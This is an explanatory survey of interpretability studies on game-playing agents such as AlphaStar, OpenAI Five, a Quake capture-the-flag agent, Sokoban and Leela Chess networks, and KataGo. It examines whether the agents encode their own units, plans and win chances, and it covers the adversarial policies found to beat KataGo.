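An agent in a maze controls one body, while a StarCraft II player may command hundreds of units with much of the opponent's army out of sight. Players of Dota 2 and Quake's capture the flag also have teammates. Agents for these games could encode many facts about themselves, from which units they control to whether they will win. Probes of the Quake and Dota 2 agents recovered several such facts. The agents' win estimates are harder to interpret, because an estimate can be accurate without encoding anything about how the agent plays.

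### Which units AlphaStar controls

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and fight until one has no buildings left. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of human players. At each step, AlphaStar's network receives an overview map and a list of units. It outputs an action, the units to carry it out, a target, and when it will next observe the game.

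*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of agents that learn from recorded games, describes this list in more detail. The list has up to 512 entries of 43 numbers each, covering all the agent's own units, the opponent's units that the agent can see, and the last known state of the opponent's buildings. According to the blogger Yekun's notes on AlphaStar's design (2019), the fields include a unit's type, its health, whether the agent had selected it, and which side it is on (its "alliance"). A probe that found "this unit is mine" in the activations would therefore recover an input, as a probe for "my rook" would in AlphaZero.

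The network never has to work out what it owns, but it does have to infer what the opponent owns. (*High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, from 2018, trained an agent for an earlier StarCraft game to estimate the opponent's hidden unit counts directly.)

In many training games, Vinyals and colleagues also gave AlphaStar a summary of a recorded human game as an input and rewarded the agent for following it. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, along with everything that appeared later. In these games, a probe for what AlphaStar was going to build might only recover the summary, and a researcher could mistake that for a plan the network had formed. The agents that played against the public received no summary.

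### AlphaStar's estimate of the result

AlphaStar's main value function predicts the result of the match, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for time. During training, it received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. In a simplified version of the training, agents won 82 per cent of their games on average when the value function had the opponent's observations and 22 per cent when it didn't.

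AlphaStar's value estimate draws on information about both armies, including information a player wouldn't have. It is used only during training. Vinyals and colleagues note that the agent can play without its value functions and needs only 55 million of its 139 million weights to do so. The policy may encode its own estimate of its chances in its recurrent state, but the value function's accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

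DeepMind (2019) published a visualisation of AlphaStar's match against the professional player MaNa, showing the actions it was considering and the result it predicted. These are outputs, so they don't reveal how the network represents its units or its prospects. The displayed prediction may also have relied on information AlphaStar did not have, because the same post describes the value function as "centralised", meaning that it uses more than one player's observations. Vinyals and colleagues' comparisons of win rates, and of the units AlphaStar built over the course of training, show how well and in what style it played, but not what its activations encode.

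AlphaStar also has value functions for the rewards it gets for following a human strategy. One of these rewards depends on how closely the agent's build order matches the one in the summary, so its value function estimates how closely the agent will follow that build order. This estimate predicts the agent's own behavior, but the designers specified what it predicts, and it concerns only the build order in one game.

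### Attention to the agent and control of extra units

AlphaStar relates the units on its list to each other through self-attention, a mechanism that Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) had examined in smaller agents in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each object, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all of which are lists of numbers. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value function.) The weight that object i gives to object j is

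w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all objects

where d is the length of the lists. The network then updates its description of object i with a sum of all the objects' v lists, weighted by w.

Zambaldi and colleagues looked at these weights in Box-World, a puzzle in which the agent, a dark grey pixel, collects coloured keys to open boxes until it reaches a gem. Most of each key's weight was on the locks it could open in one set of weights, and on the agent in another. The researchers suggest the second set might measure where each object is relative to the agent, which would help the agent navigate.

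The agent pixel evidently had a special role in the computation. But the weights show where information comes from, not how the network uses it, and the team did not report removing these weights to see whether navigation got worse. The agent is also always the same colour, so the network could identify it by appearance alone, as an Atari agent could identify its paddle.

For StarCraft II, Zambaldi and colleagues report scores on seven small tasks and one test of generalisation. For the generalisation test, they trained agents to collect minerals with two marines, then tested them with five. An agent that had learned to treat each marine as a separate unit under its control should be able to use the extra three. The best relational agent generalised better than the comparison agents, but results varied widely between training runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks. The researchers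 say more work is needed.

They also found that the StarCraft agents needed a memory of their own recent actions. When an agent orders a marine to follow a path, later observations show the marine's new location but not the path, and the agent tends to repeat the order. The recurrent state in such a game therefore tracks, among other things, what the agent has already done.

### Flags, bases and teammates in Quake

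The Quake agent of Jaderberg and colleagues received an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own viewpoint instead of a list of units. Its team, shield and flag status were displayed on the screen. The program assigned it to the red or blue team at random for each match. On indoor maps, the red team's base is red and the blue team's is blue, so the agent has to learn player-relative coding. To recognise its own base, the network has to combine the colour of the room with its current team, or remember where it started.

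The team wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and applied each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. The agent received 15 observations a second, so "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" is about a moment at most about 1.3 seconds away. If the agent is running through the entrance, a probe could predict the answer from its current location and direction.

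For each feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the agent's recurrent state on 4.5 million moments of play, balancing the "yes" and "no" cases, and tested it on other matches. They ran the same probes on an untrained network and on a weaker agent trained by ordinary self-play. They highlight the result for whether both flags were "stray", meaning that players had dropped them away from the bases. The AUC was 91 per cent for the main agent and 70 per cent for the self-play agent. This feature describes the match, and the agent only as one of its players. The self-play agent was also trained, so the difference reflects the main agent's better design and training, and does not measure how much training added to an untrained network.

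As training progressed, features of the agent's own base became readable first, followed by those of the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Features related to tagging (hitting an opponent, which sends them back to their base) and to the teammate's situation came later. The agent's own base may have come first because agents start every match there and return whenever an opponent tags them, so they probably see more of it than of anywhere else. This is a simpler explanation than the agent learning about itself before it learns about others.

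Some single neurons encoded a particular fact. The researchers looked for the activation threshold that best predicted each fact from one neuron, and kept the neurons that were right more than 97 per cent of the time over 100 matches. The main agent had four such neurons, and the self-play agent had two. One neuron was active when the agent's teammate held the opponents' flag, and another when an opponent held the agent's team's flag. Information about whether the teammate held the flag was spread over many neurons after 45,000 training games, but a single neuron encoded it by about 200,000.

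A threshold of 97 per cent is less demanding for rare events. If the teammate held the flag only 4 per cent of the time (an invented figure), always answering "no" would be right 96 per cent of the time. However, there is some independent evidence for the neuron that tracks an opponent with the flag. The researchers measured which pixels its activity was most sensitive to. At first these were on the opponent carrying the flag. Four steps later, after someone had tagged the carrier and the flag was back at base, they were on the status display. The neuron seems to respond to whichever part of the image shows where the flag is.

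These neurons encode relations between players. "My teammate has the flag" only makes sense relative to a particular player, so the network distinguishes its own side from the other and its teammate from itself. This does not show that the network encodes anything about how it or its teammate plays.

The paper's supplement also lists 56 features that describe the game from the agent's point of view. The researchers used these to sort play into typical behaviours, such as following a teammate or defending the home base. The features include which room the agent is in, whether it has just picked up or dropped a flag, whether it has tagged someone, and whether it is waiting to rejoin the game. All describe the agent's current state or what has just happened to it.

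The same paper gives good examples of dispositions that a self-model would include. The agents hit with 80 per cent of their tagging attempts, compared with 48 per cent for human players. But only 0.5 per cent of their successful tags were at long range, compared with 17 per cent for humans, possibly because the agents saw a less detailed image. To test whether the network represents its own accuracy, a researcher could probe it for whether the next attempt will hit, comparing moments when the opponent is at the same distance and angle but the agent's recent record of hits and misses differs.

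### What OpenAI Five's recurrent state predicts

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base in games that last about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five used five recurrent networks, one per hero, trained by self-play. It beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games after OpenAI opened it to the public that month, counting games that the humans abandoned as wins.

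*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) examines an agent that plays Dota 2. "Situational awareness" in the title means awareness of the situation in the game. This is unrelated to the sense Carlsmith and others use, in which a model has information about what it is and how it is being trained. For example, part of the paper examines whether the network gives similar codes to actions with similar uses, which is knowledge about Dota 2.

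The researchers trained decoders on each hero's recurrent state to predict several things about that hero or its team:

- the gold it would earn, and its rewards for kills and penalties for deaths
- its wealth rank among its teammates
- the parts of the map it would reach
- the enemy buildings its team would destroy, and the buildings it would lose
- the probability of winning

To label a future event, they gave it the value 1 on the frame before it happened and a lower value on every earlier frame:

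yₜ = max(γ × yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. With about 7.5 time steps per second, an event 30 seconds away has a label of about 0.78, and one 90 seconds away has a label of about 0.47. A decoder's output therefore indicates roughly how soon the event will happen. The training program handled games in slices of only 34 seconds, so it often had no record of whether a later event took place. In those cases, it used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing label, much as a value function learns from its own later estimates.

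Across 1,000 self-play games, predictions of the team's own objectives were most accurate around version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the enemy's kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Raiman and colleagues plot the accuracy at each stage but give no overall figure in the text. They conclude that the network plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although they write "minutes" in the abstract.

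In the first game against OG, the decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to take them. In the second game, it predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

The figure of 30 to 90 seconds may be too high, because it measures how early the first correct prediction of each event came, and a decoder that often predicts attacks will sometimes be right very early by luck. The accuracy scores account for false alarms but don't show how many occurred at a given distance in time. The decoders were also multi-layer networks, which can compute things that the recurrent state does not represent directly. If the state contains the heroes' positions and health, a decoder might learn that teams in such positions usually attack the nearest tower.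 A decoder trained on the game's observations alone would show how much the recurrent state adds.

The predictions of death are closer to being about the hero itself. The predicted chance of death rose as enemies closed in on a hero and fell as it got away. In one case, the decoder predicted that a hero would die, but it narrowly escaped. That prediction may only reflect that most heroes in that position die. The wealth rank compares the hero with its teammates, but the paper reports no result for that decoder.

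### Is a win estimate about the agent or the game?

All three systems have an output that estimates how well things will go, but they estimate different quantities.

| Agent | What the value function estimates | Weight of a reward one minute away |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Result of the match | 1 |
| OpenAI Five | Rewards for towers, kills, winning and so on | 0.93 |
| Quake agent | Weighted game events | 0.0001 |

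The weights in the last column follow from each system's discount factor and number of steps per second. In the Quake agent's value function, a reward 10 seconds away has a weight of about 0.22, but one 30 seconds away has a weight of only about 0.01. Matches last five minutes, so this value function doesn't estimate the chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together, each with its own rewards for 13 events such as capturing a flag, and adjusted these rewards during training to increase the chance of winning. Two agents could therefore give the same situation different values just because their rewards differed.

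A value function is defined on the assumption that the agent keeps following its own policy, as Choi notes in his thesis *AlphaStar* (2020). The correct value therefore depends on how the agent plays. During training, OpenAI Five developed a risky style that won quickly after a good start but had no way to recover from falling behind. An agent with that style should give a low estimate when it is slightly behind, while a more patient agent should give a higher one. But either agent's network could learn the right estimates without representing its style.

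An estimate of winning chances learned through self-play also leaves out how strong the agent is compared with its actual opponent. OpenAI Five trained against itself and its earlier versions, so it won a little over half its training games however strong it became. At the start of a match, an estimate learned from those games should be near even unless one side has better heroes, although the agent went on to win almost every game against the public. The estimate reflects which side is ahead if both play about equally well.

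Raiman and colleagues replayed the first OG game through versions of the agent from across the training run. Earlier versions estimated a lower chance of winning, and later ones came closer to the final version's estimates. The lower estimates may reflect the earlier versions' weaker play, but those versions had also learned less about Dota 2, and a network that can't tell who is ahead should stay closer to 50 per cent. To separate the two explanations, researchers could save positions from the game and have each version play on from them against the same opponent. If the early versions' estimates matched their own results better than the final version's results, the estimates would depend on how those versions play.

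Even that would not show that a network represents its own ability, since training could have built the dependence into its weights. A better test would change the agent's ability mid-match without changing the network. Jaderberg and colleagues have already made a trained agent less accurate by discarding some of its successful tags. At 40 per cent accuracy it won 90 per cent of matches against a team of scripted opponents, compared with 100 per cent at its normal accuracy of 80 per cent. They did this to compare the agent with humans and did not report whether its value estimates changed.

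If the estimates fell after several failed tags, even in situations that otherwise matched those of an unimpaired agent, the network would be keeping some record that things were going badly. Researchers could then impair the teammate instead in a second run. If the agent's estimate before a one-against-one fight fell only when its own tags had been failing, the record would be about the agent rather than how its team was doing.

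AlphaStar allows a different version of the test, because its value function receives a summary of the strategy the agent is supposed to follow. Researchers could change the summary while keeping the position the same, and check whether the predicted result changes in line with how often the agent then wins. If it did, the estimate would take account of how the agent is going to play, although the researchers would have supplied that information.

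## Do agents represent their own future moves?

A plan is more closely tied to the agent than an estimate of its chances is, because a plan describes what the agent will do. "I will go left here" is false if this particular agent turns right, whereas "There is a wall to the left" is true for any agent in the same place.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions and sets two conditions for saying that a network causally represents one. A simple model, such as a linear probe, must be able to predict the later actions from the network's present activations, and changing those activations must change the actions to match the probe's new reading. Both kinds of evidence exist for networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. But the activations might encode either the moves the agent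 will make or the best moves available, and these are usually the same in an agent that plays well.

### A route through a Sokoban level

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a model-free Sokoban agent, which has no separate component that predicts what the game will do next, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent's recurrent network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network runs three rounds of computation, or ticks, before each move.

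The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. These labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so the researchers let the agent play and labelled the squares afterwards. They used 3,000 episodes to train the probes and 1,000 to test them.

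The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the relevant square, but predicted both facts far better than probes that received the raw board. Adding activations from the surrounding squares hardly improved them, so the network seems to store each part of the route at the square it concerns. The raw board is a weak baseline, since a linear probe that sees one square or nine can't work out a route across the level. Checkpoints from the network's first 50 million training steps provide better evidence. Those with more accurate probes also solved more additional levels when they had extra time to compute before moving.

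To watch the plan form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. This gave it 15 extra ticks, over which the probes' predictions improved. In the examples they show, the decoded route grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts growing at once. Sometimes the network first formed a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

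The team then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. At chosen squares they set

g′ = g + w

where g is the square's list of activations and w is the probe's list of weights for one answer. They added "never" along the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction that leads into it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, over 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route.

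| Route and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes had weights about as large as those of the trained probes, and their success varied widely from one random probe to the next. Just disturbing the activations is evidently enough to make the agent take the longer route in some cases. The trained probes did much better, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the new route.

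Interventions work less well on difficult levels. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design, and their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Yet changing a box's encoded direction altered the agent's action as intended in only 49.3 per cent of cases, and changing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1 per cent. Counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the rates to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. The agent seemed to resist changes that would have left a box stuck, and it usually found a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening. They suggest that the activations at other squares still contained the old plan and contradicted the change.

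This agent also sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. When a circle begins, the plan is less accurate than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68), and it then improves faster than usual. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. This suggests that the agent's behaviour depends on how complete its plan is, which is a fact about the agent rather than the level. But the network need not encode that fact separately. The agent may just wander when no route is strong enough to determine its next move.

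### How the network builds the route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced the plan to individual channels of such a network. Each channel holds one activation for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels", which hold the routes of the boxes and the agent. For example, high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square.

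The route begins as short segments, because the weights that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights extend these segments square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They extend a segment more strongly in a straight line than round a corner. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and can erase a route that leads nowhere. If two routes compete at the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

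To test their labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also changed the channels directly to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for box-movement channels and 53.2 per cent for agent-movement channels, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for the probes from 2024. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had drawn partly on channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect what the agent does. Changing the agent-movement channels worked less often because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

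### Later moves in chess

Chess networks offer a different kind of evidence, because they can encode a later move without any memory from one turn to the next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's search. The network is a transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next turn after the opponent's reply. They used about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line, that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't.

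Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, where the winning move is weaker. Then they copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

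In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, which should both matter in any case, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Leela's choice of first move evidently depends on information stored at the square where its piece would land on the third move.

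Part of this information travels through one attention head, a component that passes information between squares. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single weight that links the third move's landing square to the first's. This reduced the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. They also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the first's. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

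The probe's labels were the best moves in each puzzle, not the moves Leela went on to play. But Jenner and colleagues had removed the puzzles that Leela gets wrong, because they had no reason to expect its activations to represent the best line in those puzzles. The best move and Leela's own move are therefore the same throughout their data.

### Moves the network will not play

Leela also encodes lines that it doesn't follow. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the probing to the fifth and seventh moves, where accuracy fell with distance but stayed above a random network's. Cruz then selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela starts about half the time. Altering the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to start the other line. Leela can play only one of the lines, so it encodes at least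 one third move that it won't make. Cruz can't say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer version of Leela in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke the network's computation into many small features and found which ones affected the probability of each move. They then compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two most likely moves. On average, only 7.05 per cent of the combined set appeared on both lists, and the figure fell to 1.63 per cent when the network clearly preferred one move. The network thus seems to assess its candidate moves largely separately.

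One of these features, late in the network, marks the square where the network's top choice of move will land. When the feature was active, it was on the right square 99.2 per cent of the time, and it was active on 78.7 per cent of all such squares. Its label is defined by the network's choice, good or bad, so the feature does encode "what I will do". But it appears so close to the output that it may be little more than the decision itself.

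### "What I will do" or "what is best here"?

Interventions can't show whether a network represents "what I will do" or "what is best here". If a researcher makes the network encode "left is best here", the agent will go left, just as it would if the network encoded "I will go left". A better test uses positions where the agent reliably errs. Researchers could let the agent play on from its mistakes and record its moves. They would train a probe only on positions where the agent's moves match the best ones, then apply it to the positions where the agent errs. If the probe predicted the agent's actual moves, this would support "what I will do". If it predicted the better moves, this would support "what is best here".

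The closest published test is by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied Leela's output stage to the activations of each earlier layer, which shows the move the network would output if its computation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final layer did not. Leela is trained to match the results of search, and the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the winning move, so these outputs were errors by the standard of Leela's training.

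On these failed puzzles, a probe still recovered the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on puzzles Leela solves. Probes on a random network also did worse on the failed puzzles, so those may simply be harder to probe. Again, removing the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified made the winning move less likely. Leela therefore encodes, and partly uses, the continuation of a line that it is not about to play. This is evidence against reading the encoded third move as simply a prediction of Leela's own behaviour.

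This result doesn't rule out that Leela predicts what it would do next if it played a given move. Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles where Leela gives each later winning move a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier ones are on the board. The third move they probed for is therefore both the best move and the one Leela would usually play at that point. They also selected puzzles in which some layer had found the solution, so the result may not hold for Leela's other mistakes. To test whether Leela represents its own third move or the best one, researchers would need puzzles where it would get the third move wrong even after a correct first one. They could then compare probes for the two moves. None of these chess studies reports that comparison.

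The Sokoban probes are a better starting point, because their labels come from what the agent did. Some evidence suggests that the encoded route follows the agent's choice even when a better one exists. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that the network prefers short routes only because these usually connect a box to a target first, and they used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. However, Bush and colleagues show examples of the network planning routes for boxes on boards where the agent's character is missing, which makes the plans look more like solutions to the puzzle than predictions about the agent.

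Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function that rates each action at each place. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest will do so even when the rating is wrong, so its mistakes can't show whether the activations encode ratings or predictions of its own moves. A test to distinguish them needs something other than the rating to determine the action. For example, researchers could train an agent in a game that always turns it left at squares of a certain colour, whatever it chooses. If the network encoded "left" in advance at those squares even when another direction would be better, it would be predicting what it will do. None of the Sokoban studies reports a test of this kind.

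Leela's mistakes also show that its look-ahead doesn't take into account its preference for safe play. In 87.3 per cent of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues selected, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favour safe play. When the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. An observer who knew that Leela prefers safety could predict many of these errors, yet its earlier layers still encode the follow-up to a sacrifice that the late layers will reject.

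## Does self-play lead an agent to model its opponent or itself?

A program that looks ahead has to predict its opponent's replies as well as choose its own moves. In chess and Go programs that learn by self-play, one network does both. If that network favors safe moves, as Leela's does, the search starts by assuming that the opponent favors them too. The assumption that every opponent plays like the program itself is built into the search code, so the network's activations need not encode it.

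### One step of tree search

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the search in KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. To decide which position to add, it walks down the tree from the current position and picks a move at each position on the way. Where it is KataGo's turn, it picks the move with the highest value of

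V + α × p × √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n)

Where it is the opponent's turn, it picks the move with the lowest value of

V − α × p × √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n)

V is the average estimated value, for KataGo, of the positions explored after the move, and p is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of positions explored from this point on, including the point itself, n is the number explored after the move, and α is a constant. The term with α steers the search towards high-probability moves that it has rarely tried.

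Suppose it is the opponent's turn at a position where N is 17 and α is 1, so the square root is 4. The numbers below are invented.

| Opponent's reply | p | V | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 10 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 5 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 |

The search follows reply B, which has the lowest score. KataGo's own network supplies both p and the estimates behind V. It receives the position from the opponent's side and computes p exactly as it would if it were KataGo's turn.

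Suppose this opponent plays C 60 per cent of the time. With p = 0.60, C would score −0.90 and the search would explore it next. KataGo's search has no way to use this information. It has tried C only once, so V for that move is a single estimate, and if that estimate is wrong, the search may take a long time to correct it.

KataGo's network has an extra output that predicts the opponent's next move. Its only purpose is to speed up training, and KataGo doesn't use it during play. Because KataGo is its own opponent in self-play, this output learns to predict KataGo's own replies.

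An agent can also adapt to an opponent without representing it separately. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this for any opponent whose policy stays the same:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ π(o | s) × P(s′ | s, a, o)

Here s is the current state, a the agent's action, o the opponent's action, s′ the next state and π the opponent's policy. The sum averages over the opponent's possible actions, so the result looks like an ordinary transition probability of the environment. If a goalkeeper dives left 80 per cent of the time, a striker only has to learn that shots to the right usually go in.

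A perfect player of a two-player game such as Go would not need a model of its opponent to avoid being exploited. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in these games is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play may fall short of that equilibrium.

### KataGo against opponents unlike itself

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed KataGo network and learned only from its own moves. Its search used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. The researchers had therefore given it the kind of opponent model that KataGo lacks.

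One adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won far more often when it modelled its opponent accurately. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the adversary won 15 per cent of games if its own search assumed that KataGo wasn't searching, and 88 per cent if it simulated KataGo's search in full.

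The team then restricted when KataGo could pass and trained another adversary, which learned a different trick. The adversary lets KataGo surround one of the adversary's groups with a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against an unrestricted KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

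KataGo might lose these games because it fails to predict the adversary's moves, or because it misjudges the resulting positions. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before it lost the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can remain high many moves after the game is irreversibly lost. A sound evaluation at that stage would show KataGo losing, whoever the opponent was.

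Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two boards that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Extra training on ring positions changed the same channels. The weakness therefore seems to concern the shape of a group of stones, and a novice can learn to defend against the attack without knowing anything about the attacker.

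Self-play may still have caused the gap in KataGo's knowledge. If both players misjudge rings, neither has much reason to attack one, so rings will rarely die in the training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to close the gap and trained new adversaries against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table gives the win rates of cyclic adversaries against the defended networks.

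| Defence | KataGo-style search, positions per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65 |
| More such practice, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| A transformer in place of the usual network | 65,536 | 78 |

The adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. A different adversary won 91 per cent of games against that network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, by inducing it to give away two stones for no benefit.

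Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues doubt that the usual type of network causes it. They name self-play as a likely remaining candidate, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, but they reached this by elimination and did not test it. In the nine-round defence, the network played 18 per cent of its training games against an adversary instead of a copy of itself. It learned to beat the adversaries it had met but lost to new ones whose rings differed in ways that humans find no harder to handle. If self-play is the cause, adding a few unfamiliar opponents is apparently not enough to fix the weakness. The researchers suggest training against whole populations of strategies, as AlphaStar did.

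### Agents with a built-in model of the other player

He and colleagues put the opponent into the agent's design. Their agent has one network for the state of the game and another for the opponent, which receives a hand-made summary of the opponent's behaviour, such as how often it has approached the agent or its own goal. In one version, several "expert" networks each estimate the value of every action, and the opponent network decides how much each expert counts:

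Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

where the w's depend on the opponent and add up to 1. The same position can then call for different actions against different players.

In the test, the agents played a small soccer game against a scripted opponent that chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. The table gives average rewards, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Agent | Against attackers | Against defenders |
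|---|---|---|
| Trained on attackers only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained on defenders only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained on both, no opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Trained on both, opponent network | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| Trained on both, opponent network and experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The agent trained only against defenders lost to attackers more often than it beat them. Training against both reduced the ordinary agent's performance, though it still did reasonably well, and using an opponent network recovered most of the loss. This opponent has only two modes, and the designers chose the features that reveal them, so the experiment shows that opponent information is useful, but not that an agent would learn to represent it unprompted.

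Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent use its own policy as the model of the other player. The network computes

policy, value = f(state, own goal, estimate of the other's goal)

To estimate the other player's goal, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the estimate to make the move it just saw more probable. Suppose the other player steps towards an orange coin. If the agent would make that move with probability 0.6 when collecting orange coins and 0.2 when collecting blue ones, the estimate shifts towards orange.

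Like KataGo's search, this method assumes that the other player chooses moves as the agent would, but it allows that player to have a different goal. In a cooperative game with coins of three colours, each player had a colour that the other did not know. Both players gained from collecting coins of either player's colour and lost from collecting coins of the third. Agents using the method learned to collect more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Comparison agents that only predicted the partner's next action were right about half the time, but collected coins of those two colours equally often. In a competitive game, agents using the method won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against the comparison agents. Across three games, agents using the method identified the other player's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

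The advantage was smaller in a game where one player had to hold a door open for the other. An agent can simulate a partner in the other role only after it has learned to play that role itself. Raileanu and colleagues leave unfamiliar partners and players who deviate from "just like the self" to future work.

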